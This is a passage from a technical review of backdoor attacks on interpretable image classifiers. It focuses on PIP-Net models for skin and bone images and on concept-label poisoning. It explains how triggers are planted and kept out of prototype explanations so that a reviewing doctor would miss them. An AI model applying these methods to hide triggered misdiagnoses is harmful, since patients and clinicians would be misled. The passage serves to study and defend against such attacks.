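PIP-Net's normal training already contains most of the necessary machinery. The attack takes over its comparison of two distorted views of one image, but compares the reference with the copy instead. If $z$ is the distribution over channels that the reference gives to one cell of the grid, and $\hat z$ is the distribution that the copy gives to that cell, their misalignment is

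$$m = -\log\,(z \cdot \hat z).$$

Suppose there are only two channels, and the reference gives 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. If the copy gives the same values, the product is 0.82 and the misalignment is 0.20. If it swaps them, the product falls to 0.18 and the misalignment rises to 1.71.

The red herring objective does not require plausible evidence. Such evidence probably appears because of how PIP-Net calculates its scores. The weights cannot be negative, so the network can make "malignant" score highest only by activating malignant prototypes more or benign ones less. If it has no prototype for the trigger, it must use existing ones, whose pictures show real lesions. Baniecki and Biecek similarly suggest that the network matches some other prototype because none exists for the trigger, but they did not test this separately.

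The same arithmetic makes a perfect disguise impossible. The weights are the same for a clean image and its triggered version, so the label can change only if at least one presence score changes. In the earlier example of six prototypes, raising the fourth presence score to 1.0 was enough to make "benign" win by 3.9 to 3.1. A disguising attack could make only that change, so the doctor would still see all the malignant evidence, along with one new benign patch. A red herring attack might also lower the fifth and sixth scores, so the doctor would see hardly any sign of malignancy.

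Changing a single cell barely raises the misalignment measure, because the measure is an average over the whole grid. In the version of PIP-Net that Nauta and colleagues built on an encoder called ConvNeXt, the grid has 26 by 26 cells, or 676. Suppose the trigger changes one cell enough that its product drops to 0.01. The misalignment for that cell is then 4.6, but this adds only 0.007 to the average. The presence score of the new prototype can still jump from 0 to nearly 1, because PIP-Net takes the highest value anywhere in the image. An attacker can therefore almost fully meet the requirement for a similar explanation and still change the label.

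Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker with full access to the model and the data. In a hospital's supply chain, an outside trainer fits that description. A clinic that only supplies images does not control the training, so it cannot add a reward for similar explanations. Its backdoor would be closer to the naive kind, which may be easier to notice, but the study did not test an attacker with so little access.

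### The tests on skin photographs and bone X-rays

The skin photographs came from ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images and 8,238 test images in nine classes. Baniecki and Biecek merged the nine classes into two, labelling ordinary moles benign and everything else malignant, including a class of unknown lesions that makes up a quarter of the test set. Some of the classes labelled malignant, such as dermatofibroma, are not cancers, so the network learned to separate ordinary moles from other lesions. About 70% of the test images are labelled malignant, so a program that always answered "malignant" would be about 70% accurate.

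The X-rays came from MURA, a collection of 36,808 training images and 3,197 test images of bones and joints, each labelled normal or abnormal. Abnormal images make up 48% of the test set.

For each collection, the researchers trained PIP-Nets with three encoders, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-T. As the trigger, they placed one of four small patches in a random corner of each image, in both training and testing. This is harder for the attacker than using a single patch in a fixed position, because the network has to learn sixteen combinations of patch and corner. The table gives averages over three runs of each experiment, with clean accuracy before and after the attack.

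| Images and encoder | Disguising: clean accuracy | Disguising: attack success | Red herring: clean accuracy | Red herring: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 86.3% to 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3% to 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 87.3% to 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0% to 85.8% | 90.5% |
| Skin, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% to 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6% to 87.6% | 97.3% |
| X-ray, ResNet-18 | 81.2% to 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% to 74.8% | 77.9% |
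| X-ray, ResNet-50 | 82.2% to 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2% to 79.5% | 84.5% |
| X-ray, ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% to 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6% to 82.2% | 95.8% |

The red herring attack succeeded more often than the disguising attack in all six pairs. This makes sense, because requiring the explanation to stay the same gives the network less room to change the label. The disguising attack also usually reduced clean accuracy more. Baniecki and Biecek describe a trade-off between clean accuracy, similarity of explanations and attack success. They did not tune their training to find the best compromise, so a determined attacker could probably get better results than those in the table.

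Both attacks worked best on ConvNeXt-T, which was also the most accurate encoder before the attack. On these results, a hospital that chose its encoder for accuracy would get the one most vulnerable to attack. On skin photographs, ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little for a client to notice. The ResNets on X-rays were the hardest to attack, which the researchers attribute to these networks also being harder to train for their normal task.

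Some of these averages come from runs that varied widely. For the disguising attack on skin photographs with ResNet-50, the success rate had a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points over the three runs. For the red herring attack on X-rays with ResNet-18, the clean accuracy after the attack had a standard deviation of 7.4 points. At least one of the X-ray runs must have damaged the network enough to make someone running an ordinary accuracy test suspicious.

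The attack success rate here counts changes in either direction, so it combines missed cancers with false alarms, which have very different consequences. Baniecki and Biecek also don't report how often the same patches change the original network's predictions. Some changes would occur without any backdoor, as with the stickers on traffic signs. With success rates of 75 to 97%, the backdoor must account for most of the effect, but somewhat less than the table suggests.

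### How far the explanations moved

To measure how much the trigger disturbs an explanation, the researchers calculated misalignment twice for each network. They compared the reference's encoding of a clean image first with the copy's encoding of the same image, then with the copy's encoding of the triggered version. The ratio of the two values measures the extra change that the trigger causes.

In the disguising attack, the trigger raised misalignment to about 1.3 times its clean value on average, with the six ratios between 1.1 and 1.6. In the red herring attack, the average was 26 times the clean value, and the ratios ranged from 4.5 to 88. The two ConvNeXt networks, with ratios of 39 and 88, raise that average, while the four ResNets stay between 4.5 and 10.5. Baniecki and Biecek warn against comparing the raw values across datasets and encoders, because it is not obvious how to put them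 on a common scale. The ratios avoid part of this problem because each compares values within a single network.

These figures confirm that training produced the behavior it rewarded, but they are weaker evidence of what a doctor would see. Misalignment is measured over the whole grid, including cells that no class score depends on, and one decisive new prototype hardly changes it. It also doesn't measure whether a rectangle falls on the trigger. The study doesn't report how many successful attacks left the trigger outside every displayed rectangle, which would be the most useful number for a defender.

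The raw misalignment values may give defenders a clue. In the red herring networks, even clean images had higher misalignment than triggered images had in the corresponding disguising networks (18.5 versus 2.19 on skin photographs with ResNet-18, for example). A client who sent out a working PIP-Net for further training could compare its explanations of clean images before and after, and might be suspicious of a large shift. But honest further training also changes explanations, and the researchers did not measure by how much. A client who never had the original network cannot make this comparison.

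### What the local explanations showed

For individual images, Baniecki and Biecek show the patches that contributed most to each class, along with ten similar patches for each prototype. In one X-ray example, a trigger changes the prediction from abnormal to normal. A single patch accounts for most of each class score, and neither patch contains the trigger. In an example of full disguise, the prediction changes because one new prototype appears, which looks like ordinary evidence. In a red herring example, the explanation includes further evidence for the wrong label.

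Rectangles simplify what a PIP-Net calculates, so the researchers also drew heat maps of the similarity scores. As with the rectangles, the heat maps looked alike for clean and triggered images under the disguising attack, but different under the red herring attack.

A patch in the corner can raise a prototype's similarity score at the lesion because each cell of the grid depends on a much larger part of the photograph than the rectangle drawn around it. The rectangle therefore shows where the prototype responded but not what made it respond. Researchers who design prototype networks know about this problem, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes a measure of how much a prototype's similarity score falls when someone disturbs the pixels outside its highlighted region.

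The attack sometimes failed. In some examples the prediction did not change, in others the prediction changed but the explanation highlighted the trigger, and in others both failures occurred. Baniecki and Biecek say that the failures were confined to one of the four corners or one of the four triggers, and that the network would then highlight the patch as a reason. A network that had learned three corners and missed the fourth would succeed roughly 75% of the time, which is close to the rate for the X-ray networks with ResNets, but this explanation is a guess because they do not report rates by corner. These failures mean that a hospital could occasionally see a trigger in an explanation even when the attacker tried to hide it, so even a single highlighted corner mark deserves investigation.

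PIP-Net can abstain when its class scores are near zero, but this probably does not protect against the backdoor. Baniecki and Biecek found that the medical PIP-Nets accepted most bird photographs as familiar, even with thresholds more favourable than the one in the original tests. They did not test abstention on medical images with triggers, but those images still show a lesion and the backdoor adds evidence for a class, so the scores are unlikely to be near zero.

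No doctors took part in the study. Baniecki and Biecek argue that people tend to accept a prototype match when the two patches look alike, which they call visual confirmation bias, and that this bias would help a backdoor stay hidden. That is plausible, but their evidence consists of pictures they selected and judged themselves. The trigger also remains visible in the photograph. A dermatologist looking at the whole image might notice an odd patch in the corner even if the explanation leaves it out, or might mistake it for one of the stickers and rulers common in such photographs. Only an experiment with doctors could show how often each would happen.

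### Why the global explanation did not reveal the backdoor

Someone who buys a PIP-Net can also inspect all its prototypes before using it. Nauta and colleagues write that this set "shows the entire reasoning of the model". Baniecki and Biecek examined a backdoored skin network built on ConvNeXt-T and displayed the ten closest patches for each of the 70 prototypes it used. None of the patches showed a trigger.

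PIP-Net illustrates its prototypes with patches from images the viewer supplies, and these images contained no triggers. The list of weights is complete, so it would include a prototype that responds to the trigger, but the viewer would see only patches of ordinary skin beside it.

If the viewer's images did include the trigger, the backdoor's visibility would depend on how the network uses the trigger. Suppose first that one prototype responds only to the trigger. With ten or more triggered images in the set, all ten patches could show the trigger, and the prototype would stand out as a row of identical corner marks. With only one triggered image, the row would contain one corner mark and nine unrelated patches.

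Now suppose that the trigger activates a prototype that also responds to ordinary skin. PIP-Net's training pushes presence scores towards 0 or 1, so many patches may have almost the same score and compete for the ten places. If 2,000 ordinary images and 250 triggered ones were effectively tied, and the ten patches were a random draw from them, the row would contain about one triggered patch on average. The chance that it contained none would be

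$$\left(\frac{2000}{2250}\right)^{10} \approx 0.31.$$

So even a viewer with hundreds of triggered images could easily miss the connection, or notice one odd patch among nine normal ones and dismiss it.

The disguising attack is even harder to catch this way, because its training pushes the encoding of a triggered image towards that of the clean version. If the patch in the corner raises the presence score of a prototype located on the lesion, the picture shows the lesion and cuts off the corner. Adding triggered images to the set would then produce more pictures of lesions. Instead of reading a global explanation, the viewer would need to compare each triggered image with its clean version and look for prototypes whose presence scores differ.

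Whether the client has any triggered images depends on the attack. In the scenario that Baniecki and Biecek studied, the attacker adds triggers during training and delivers only the finished network, so the client's own images are clean and none of them would show the trigger. If the attacker is instead a clinic that supplied altered images, the client's training data contains the triggers, and picturing the prototypes with all of that data at least gives them a chance to appear. A client should therefore not picture prototypes only with a small, carefully cleaned set of test images.

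### Different predictions with the same explanation

ProtoPNet's explanations have a related weakness even without an attacker. In a theoretical paper, *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) show that two images can have the same explanation but different predictions. This happens because ProtoPNet displays only the prototypes with the highest similarity scores, and the number it displays is arbitrary.

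They give an example with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. The emperor penguin's prototypes are a beak and a yellow neck patch, the royal penguin's are a beak and yellow crests, and a black back with a white belly counts for both. One image has similarity scores of 1 and 3 for the emperor's two prototypes, 1 for the shared one, and 8 and 2 for the royal's two. With the network's weights, the totals are

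$$\text{emperor} = 10\cdot 1 + 10\cdot 3 + 7\cdot 1 = 47, \qquad \text{royal} = 5\cdot 1 + 10\cdot 8 + 15\cdot 2 = 115.$$

The network predicts a royal penguin. If it displays only the top prototype, the explanation is the royal beak with a score of 8. In another image, the emperor's prototypes score 6 and 7 and everything else is the same. The royal total is still 115, but the emperor total is now 137, so the network predicts an emperor penguin. The top prototype is still the royal beak, with a score of 8.

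An attacker could use this gap by strengthening only prototypes that stay too weak to appear on the list. Longer lists make this harder. PIP-Net's local explanation can list every prototype with a presence score above 0.1, which leaves little room for hidden contributions. But a doctor who looks only at the strongest patch for each class will miss the weaker prototypes, just as the reader of a one-item list would.

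Soria and colleagues propose a stricter kind of explanation that contains enough information to guarantee the prediction. It consists of a set $E$ of pairs, each made up of a prototype and a cell of the grid. Write $v$ for the image, $f$ for the encoder, $\kappa$ for the whole classifier and $c$ for its prediction. The explanation is correct if

$$\text{for all images } x:\quad \phi_E\big(f(x), f(v)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c,$$

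where $\phi_E$ is the condition that $x$ agrees with $v$ on everything the pairs in $E$ imply. To find such a set without expensive search, they use the fact that distances limit one another. If a cell lies at distance 0.2 from the royal beak, and the royal beak lies at distance 3 from the yellow neck patch, the cell must be between 2.8 and 3.2 from the yellow neck patch. Limits on distances give limits on similarity scores, and these give limits on the class totals. Once the limits rule out every other class, the explanation is sufficient.

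In the six-prototype example, the disguising attack raised the fourth presence score to 1.0. If that score were unknown, the "benign" total could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.9, while the "malignant" total is 3.1. A sufficient explanation of the "benign" prediction would therefore have to include the fourth prototype, so a doctor could not miss the change by reading only the top of a list. But the guarantee covers only what happens after the encoder. The explanation identifies the prototypes that decided the prediction, not the pixels that activated them, so it would still omit the corner patch.

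The original method relies on distances between stored prototypes, which PIP-Net doesn't have. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends it to other prototype architectures. Both papers support the general point that prototype explanations can leave out decisive information, but neither tests a backdoored network, so they don't replicate the PIP-Net attack.

### Replications and comparisons

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the attack or a reply disputing it. The evidence thus comes from one research team, one prototype architecture and two binary classification tasks. Baniecki and Biecek say their approach would work with other prototype networks, but they tried the backdoor only on PIP-Net, whose training objective they could adapt with little effort.

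Having more classes could make a disguise easier or harder. A network that distinguishes eight skin diagnoses has more prototypes, so the attacker may find a less conspicuous one to raise. But the attacker would have to keep the explanations plausible for eight classes instead of two, and a doctor would have more chances to notice a problem.

Baniecki and Biecek also did not attack a plain ConvNeXt with the same triggers and images for comparison, so their results cannot show whether prototypes make a network more or less vulnerable. They conclude that prototype networks offer no stronger guarantees than black boxes and may create a false sense of security. They also suggest considering concept bottleneck models for secure applications, though they had not tested a backdoor in one. The claim about guarantees is well supported for PIP-Net and an attacker who controls the training. It is still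 unknown whether doctors would trust a backdoored PIP-Net more than a backdoored black box.

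## Why can a prototype differ from what its picture suggests?

A prototype network matches image parts by comparing their vectors, but a person reading its explanation can only compare the pictures. The backdoors in PIP-Net could stay hidden because these two comparisons can disagree. Two image parts that look nothing alike may have nearly the same vector. The highlighted box may leave out the pixels that produced the score. A reader may also see a resemblance only because the explanation presents two parts as a match. These problems occur even in networks that nobody has attacked, and researchers had studied them for several years before anyone reported a backdoor in a PIP-Net.

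### When similar vectors come from different pictures

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstration in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They argue that a person can understand a ProtoPNet's explanation only if whatever the network scores as similar also looks similar to the person, and vice versa. They showed each condition failing in a separate experiment with bird photographs.

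In one experiment, they started from a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and a prototype that it had located in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for tiny changes to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere. If $S$ is the set of grid cells where the prototype matched and $S'$ the set where they wanted it to match, the search maximised

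$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{j \in S'} s_j \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the prototype's similarity score at cell $j$. No pixel could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people don't notice. In one example, the network then found the bird's head on its stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received, and still named the right species.

The attack is an adversarial example aimed at the explanation. The researchers tested it on 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two encoders, trying to move the five strongest prototypes. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training on deliberately perturbed images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with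 ResNet-34, a loss few hospitals would accept.

The other experiment is closer to a backdoor because it changes the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves artefacts that people barely see. Such artefacts could also arise by accident if one clinic stores its images differently from another. The researchers tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals.

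| Encoder | Accuracy with the artefacts | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss in accuracy came from the compressed species. If each half contributed about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had learned to treat the compression artefacts as a sign of those species, but their explanations showed bird parts matched with similar bird parts and did not indicate the compression.

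ProtoPNet takes its prototype pictures from training images, so the pictures in this experiment did contain the artefacts, but too faintly for readers to see. An attacker who supplied images with an equally faint trigger could expect it to go unnoticed too, so prototype projection helps a defender only when the trigger is visible. Unlike a backdoored network, which passes a test on clean images, these networks failed on ordinary photographs, and such a test would have revealed the problem.

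Randomly compressing images of every species during training brought the two accuracies to within two percentage points of each other. Similarity scores also became steadier, but they still shifted somewhat when the artefacts disappeared. Someone looking for an unknown trigger couldn't use this remedy, because it requires knowing which feature to randomise.

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, on handwritten digits, with prototypes that represent whole images. The network draws its prototypes with a decoder, which turns a vector back into a picture. The paper describes a network that classifies accurately and displays prototypes resembling a 0, but treats them internally more like a 1. Handwritten digits are very different from medical images, and a ProtoPNet shows real patches instead of drawings,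 but this is another architecture in which a prototype's picture doesn't match its vector.

### Bird prototypes made from car photographs

Baniecki and Biecek tested how much the pictures matter by replacing them altogether. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network whose encoder is a vision transformer. A transformer divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four such vectors $p_1, \dots, p_4$, and its similarity to four patches $z_1, \dots, z_4$ of a new image is

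$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{p_k \cdot z_k}{\lVert p_k \rVert\,\lVert z_k \rVert}.$$

Each term compares the directions of two vectors and is at most 1, so a perfect match scores 4.

Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT has a projection stage. The researchers first trained it on 200 bird species. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar part found in a collection of car photographs, and adjusted the last layer to the new prototypes. For comparison, they did the same with 2,044 photographs of 13 other bird species. The table shows the accuracy on the original 200 species, averaged over five runs.

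| Encoder | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the CaiT encoder, car parts worked as well as parts of unfamiliar birds, and the network lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest encoder, lost 6.7 points, which a client who knew the original accuracy would probably notice. Size alone does not explain the difference, because CaiT is smaller than DeiT-Small and lost less. Accuracy fell further, to between 68.6% and 77.1%, when the researchers simply used car photographs in the normal projection stage. They suggest that this larger drop may be why nobody had noticed the weakness before.

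Some of the resulting matches look almost reasonable. One prototype linked black wings to black car doors, and others linked blue or red feathers to blue or red paintwork. In another case, the strongest evidence for a species was that the bird's eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

Each picture in this experiment correctly shows the car part its vector came from, but a high score doesn't mean that the bird photograph contains something like that part. The last layer can use any scores that differ consistently from one species to another, even if the prototypes are meaningless. A surveyor can work out a position from its distances to enough landmarks, whatever the landmarks are, and 2,000 car parts may locate a bird photograph among the species in much the same way. Baniecki and Biecek did not test this explanation, but it fits the small loss of accuracy.

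High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the pictures describe what the network responds to. However, the experiment did not plant a backdoor, since there is no trigger and no image receives a label chosen by an attacker. Anyone who looked at the prototypes would also notice that they show cars. Prototypes from unfamiliar birds would be much harder to spot, and so, presumably, would prototypes from a different disease that an outside trainer had put in a skin cancer model.

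This attack needs a projection stage, which PIP-Net lacks, so the PIP-Net backdoors did not rely on it. No one seems to have combined replaced prototypes with a backdoor in the same network. An attacker who controls training might use both to choose which pictures accompany a triggered prediction, but that is speculation.

### Pixels outside the highlighted box

Even if a prototype's picture fits its vector, the box drawn on the new image may be misleading. Each layer of a convolutional encoder computes a cell from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, whose cells in turn depend on neighbourhoods further down. The region of the original image that can affect a cell is its receptive field. If layer $l$ reads a square of $k_l$ by $k_l$ cells and layer $i$ reduces the width of the grid by a factor of $s_i$, the receptive field has a width of

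$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} s_i$$

pixels. For a ResNet-34, this comes to 899 pixels, four times the width of a 224-pixel photograph. A cell in the final 7 by 7 grid nominally stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but it can draw on the entire photograph. Nearby pixels usually have the most influence. In a vision transformer such as DeiT, every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer onwards.

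Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a prototype's score depends on pixels outside the box used to illustrate it. For each bird photograph in the test set, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew the usual box around its strongest matches. They then searched for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the score. If the box showed everything the prototype depended on, no such change could affect the score.

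They tested ProtoPNet and three related models, all with a ResNet-34 encoder: ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes; and TesNet, which measures similarity differently. The table gives the average share of the prototype's score that was lost and the accuracy before and after the changes. The last two columns give the same figures for networks trained with their proposed remedy.

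| Network | Score lost | Accuracy | Score lost with remedy | Accuracy with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% to 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5% to 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% to 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% to 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% to 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9% to 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% to 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6% to 81.5% |

In ProtoPNet, the changes also let an average of 13.5 prototypes of other species overtake the previously strongest one. When Sacha and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a VGG-16 encoder, which has a narrower receptive field, the lost share fell from 23.7% to 7.0%. This is evidence that the receptive field is a cause, although the two encoders differ in other ways.

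The remedy passes each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box masked, and penalises differences between the two heat maps. It also covers random rectangles in the training images. ProtoPNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs did not fall, but the second pass makes training take about 40% longer on average. For TesNet, the random rectangles alone were enough.

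These tests used changes computed for each photograph, and none of the networks had a backdoor. Still, the results suggest that ordinary training already allows a patch in the corner to raise a score on the lesion. The remedy might reduce this effect for a developer who trains on images from an untrusted clinic, but it would not help a client who receives a finished network from an untrusted trainer.

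That client could still use the idea behind the test by covering everything outside a box and checking whether the score drops. If a patch in the corner had raised the score of a prototype on the lesion, covering the corner should lower it again. Scores in ordinary networks also drop somewhat when this is done, so the client would need to know how large a drop is normal. No one appears to have tried this on a backdoored prototype network.

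The shape of the box causes a separate problem. If a prototype's strong matches lie in the background on both sides of a bird, the rectangular box that encloses them contains mostly bird. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show an example in which the heat map highlights irrelevant background while the box covers the foreground. They outline the active area instead, which corrects the shape but still leaves out distant pixels that affect the score. Prototypical Relevance Propagation addresses those pixels more directly by tracing a score back to individual pixels.

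### Readers who expect a match

The largest body of evidence on how people read these explanations comes from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021). It recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 50 to each of 19 studies. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain predictions with heat maps, Grad-CAM and BagNet. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The main studies used bird photographs and left out species names, so that participants had to judge the explanation rather than rely on what they knew about birds.

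In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four different predictions about the same photograph and had to pick the correct prediction. The table gives the results for birds.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct prediction picked from four |
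|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for a claim one has just been given. ProtoPNet did better than the other three on this measure, but its explanations still carried little information. If a network is right 85% of the time and its users respond as these participants did, the probability that a prediction is right once its explanation has convinced the user is

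$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.732}{0.85 \times 0.732 + 0.15 \times 0.536} \approx 0.89.$$

A convincing explanation would thus raise the user's justified confidence only from 85% to 89%.

Choosing among four explanations makes confirmation bias less of a problem, because at most one can be correct. ProtoPNet's users clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing, but Grad-CAM's users did better still, although Grad-CAM is one of the post-hoc methods that prototype networks were supposed to improve on. These results are for photographs the network had classified correctly. The researchers repeated the four-way task on misclassified photographs only for the two heat-map methods, and participants picked the right class 26.4% and 32.0% of the time.

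Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. Their ratings were almost unrelated to ProtoTree's scores (correlation 0.06) and had no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Hoffmann and colleagues used noise to produce the same disagreement between people and networks, but here it appears on ordinary photographs.

Despite their results, participants valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk task, such as interpreting a road scene for a self-driving car. People may therefore want explanations most where misplaced trust would do the most harm.

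Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small sample and that the tasks were far from real use. They also simplified the explanations, and for ProtoTree, participants judged only the last two decisions in the tree. Doctors know their images much better than these participants knew birds, which might protect them. But Hoffmann and colleagues argue that flawed explanations are easy to notice in pictures of birds and harder to notice in medical images, which people are less naturally equipped to read.

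Davoodi and colleagues object to HIVE's design, saying that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently when the options have no agreed meaning, and that HIVE hid the similarity scores on which the networks base their decisions. Their own study, also on Mechanical Turk, covered six prototype methods with photographs of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and related animals. Participants had to pass a qualification test, and in the first experiment they chose the better of two prototypes from different methods. The study assessed separately whether a prototype makes sense on its own, whether it resembles the part it matches, and whether the decision as a whole is understandable.

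Their criticism applies more to the similarity ratings in HIVE than to the four-way task, which has a right answer. Neither study included doctors, drivers or triggered images. The wrong predictions in HIVE were ordinary mistakes, and a red herring backdoor might produce explanations that are either more or less persuasive than those.

### Newer architectures and measures

Supporters of prototype networks can reply that most of this evidence concerns ProtoPNet and its early relatives, and that later designs were meant to close the gap. The designers of one, PIP-Net, trained it on distorted views so that patches that look alike to people would also share a prototype. PIP-Net is the only later design that researchers have tested with a backdoor, and they succeeded in hiding it.

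ProtoPool is designed to make prototypes more local. It scores a prototype by its highest similarity in the image minus its average similarity, so a match that occurs everywhere counts for little. When Sacha and colleagues changed the surrounding pixels, ProtoPool's scores fell less than ProtoPNet's, but its boxes moved more. Its old and new boxes overlapped by 68% of their combined area, compared with 76% for ProtoPNet.

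Baniecki and Biecek report that Pach and colleagues (2025) make convolutional prototype networks more interpretable by aligning prototypes with parts of the object and separating colour from other visual features. This might prevent some of the colour matches between birds and cars. Turbé and colleagues (2024) propose measures for ProtoViT, including consistency and stability. *ProtoQuant* (2026) includes a test much like that of Sacha and colleagues.

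*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) offers the broadest collection of measures. It provides software for 22 measures, 13 of them new, and applies them to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. One of its four datasets changes the backgrounds between training and testing to check whether prototypes stay on the animal. This is a useful test for shortcuts, but the datasets contain birds, other animals and cars, with no medical images or planted triggers.

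As of October 2026, no one appears to have tested whether any of these measures can distinguish a backdoored prototype network from a clean one. They may fail to do so if the tester's images are clean. The disguising attack on PIP-Net keeps the encodings of clean images close to the original network's, so a measure that depends only on those encodings should hardly change. Measures that alter the image are more likely to work, because the alterations might reveal the network's sensitivity to a patch in the corner. However, Sacha and colleagues searched only for changes that lower the strongest prototype's score, and a trigger may work by raising a different prototype's score.

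## How is a backdoor planted through the concept labels?

The PIP-Net attacks could stay hidden because a prototype's vector can represent something different from what its picture shows. A concept bottleneck model displays concept names instead of pictures. It learns the concepts from values recorded for each training image, such as "black wing: yes" or "bone spur: no", and an attacker can plant a concept-level trigger by editing those values.

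Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* as the first systematic study of such attacks. It was published in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026, following an earlier preprint version with the same title (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). They call their two methods CAT and CAT+. *Guarding the Gate* proposes a defence against them, ConceptGuard. Other researchers have used concepts as triggers in image-and-text models such as CLIP.

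The data contain images of birds, animals and everyday objects, but no medical images. Lai and colleagues listed their code as "coming soon" on the project page while the work was under review, and there appears to be no independent replication.

### What the attacker changes

Each training example for a concept model consists of an image $x$, recorded concept values $c$ and a label $y$. The attacker chooses a target class and a trigger $t$, which is a list of concepts with a fixed value for each. In a share of the examples from other classes, the attacker then makes the change

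$$(x,\; c,\; y) \;\rightarrow\; (x,\; c \oplus t,\; y_{\text{target}}),$$

where $c \oplus t$ means the original concept values with the trigger's values written over them. The image stays as it was. The attacker can read the whole training set but has no control over the architecture, the settings or the training itself.

Lai and colleagues argue that this access is realistic because concept labels often come from public checklists or crowd workers. But the attacker they describe is more like an annotation company, or an employee who manages the finished dataset, because a single crowd worker sees only some of the images and usually doesn't assign the final label.

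It isn't obvious how the model learns the link, because the altered photographs carry no visible mark. Lai and colleagues use joint training, in which the second stage receives the first stage's scores and not the altered records. The second stage can therefore connect the trigger with the target class only if the first stage outputs the trigger for at least some of the altered photographs, presumably because it has memorised them. The attack should be easier in independent training, where the second stage would receive the altered records directly, but the study does not compare the two.

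The attack also leaves a trace in the labels that the study doesn't discuss. With 200 bird species, an average species makes up 0.5% of the photographs. An attacker who relabels 10% of the data as one species raises its share to 10.5%, and about 95% of the photographs labeled as that species then show other birds. Even at a poisoning rate of 1%, the species' share triples and two-thirds of its photographs are wrong. Anyone who counted the labels or looked through the photographs of each species would notice. The trace is much fainter in a medical dataset with two equally common diagnoses, where the same 10% would raise one diagnosis from 50% to 60% of the data, and only one in six of its images would have a false label.

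### How CAT and CAT+ choose the trigger concepts

CAT fits a simple classifier that separates the target class from the other classes using the recorded concepts, and picks the concepts with the smallest weights, which hardly affect the classification. It then sets all of these concepts to whichever value is rarer in the dataset. Lai and colleagues reason that changes to unimportant concepts attract less attention.

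CAT+ adds one concept at a time. At each step, it chooses the concept and value that score highest on a measure that Lai and colleagues say reflects correlation with the target label. The two methods therefore select concepts in nearly opposite ways, as an invented example with five concepts shows.

Suppose the target class is "tern" and the attacker alters the record of a crow. In the simple classifier, positive weights count towards "tern" and negative weights count against it. CAT chooses the long tail and the crest, because their weights are closest to zero, and marks both as present. Now suppose that 5% of all the birds are terns, but terns make up 20% of the birds with a white belly and 9% of those without black wings. CAT+ would choose the white belly first and then the absence of black wings.

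| Concept | Weight for "tern" | Crow's true record | Record after CAT | Record after CAT+ |
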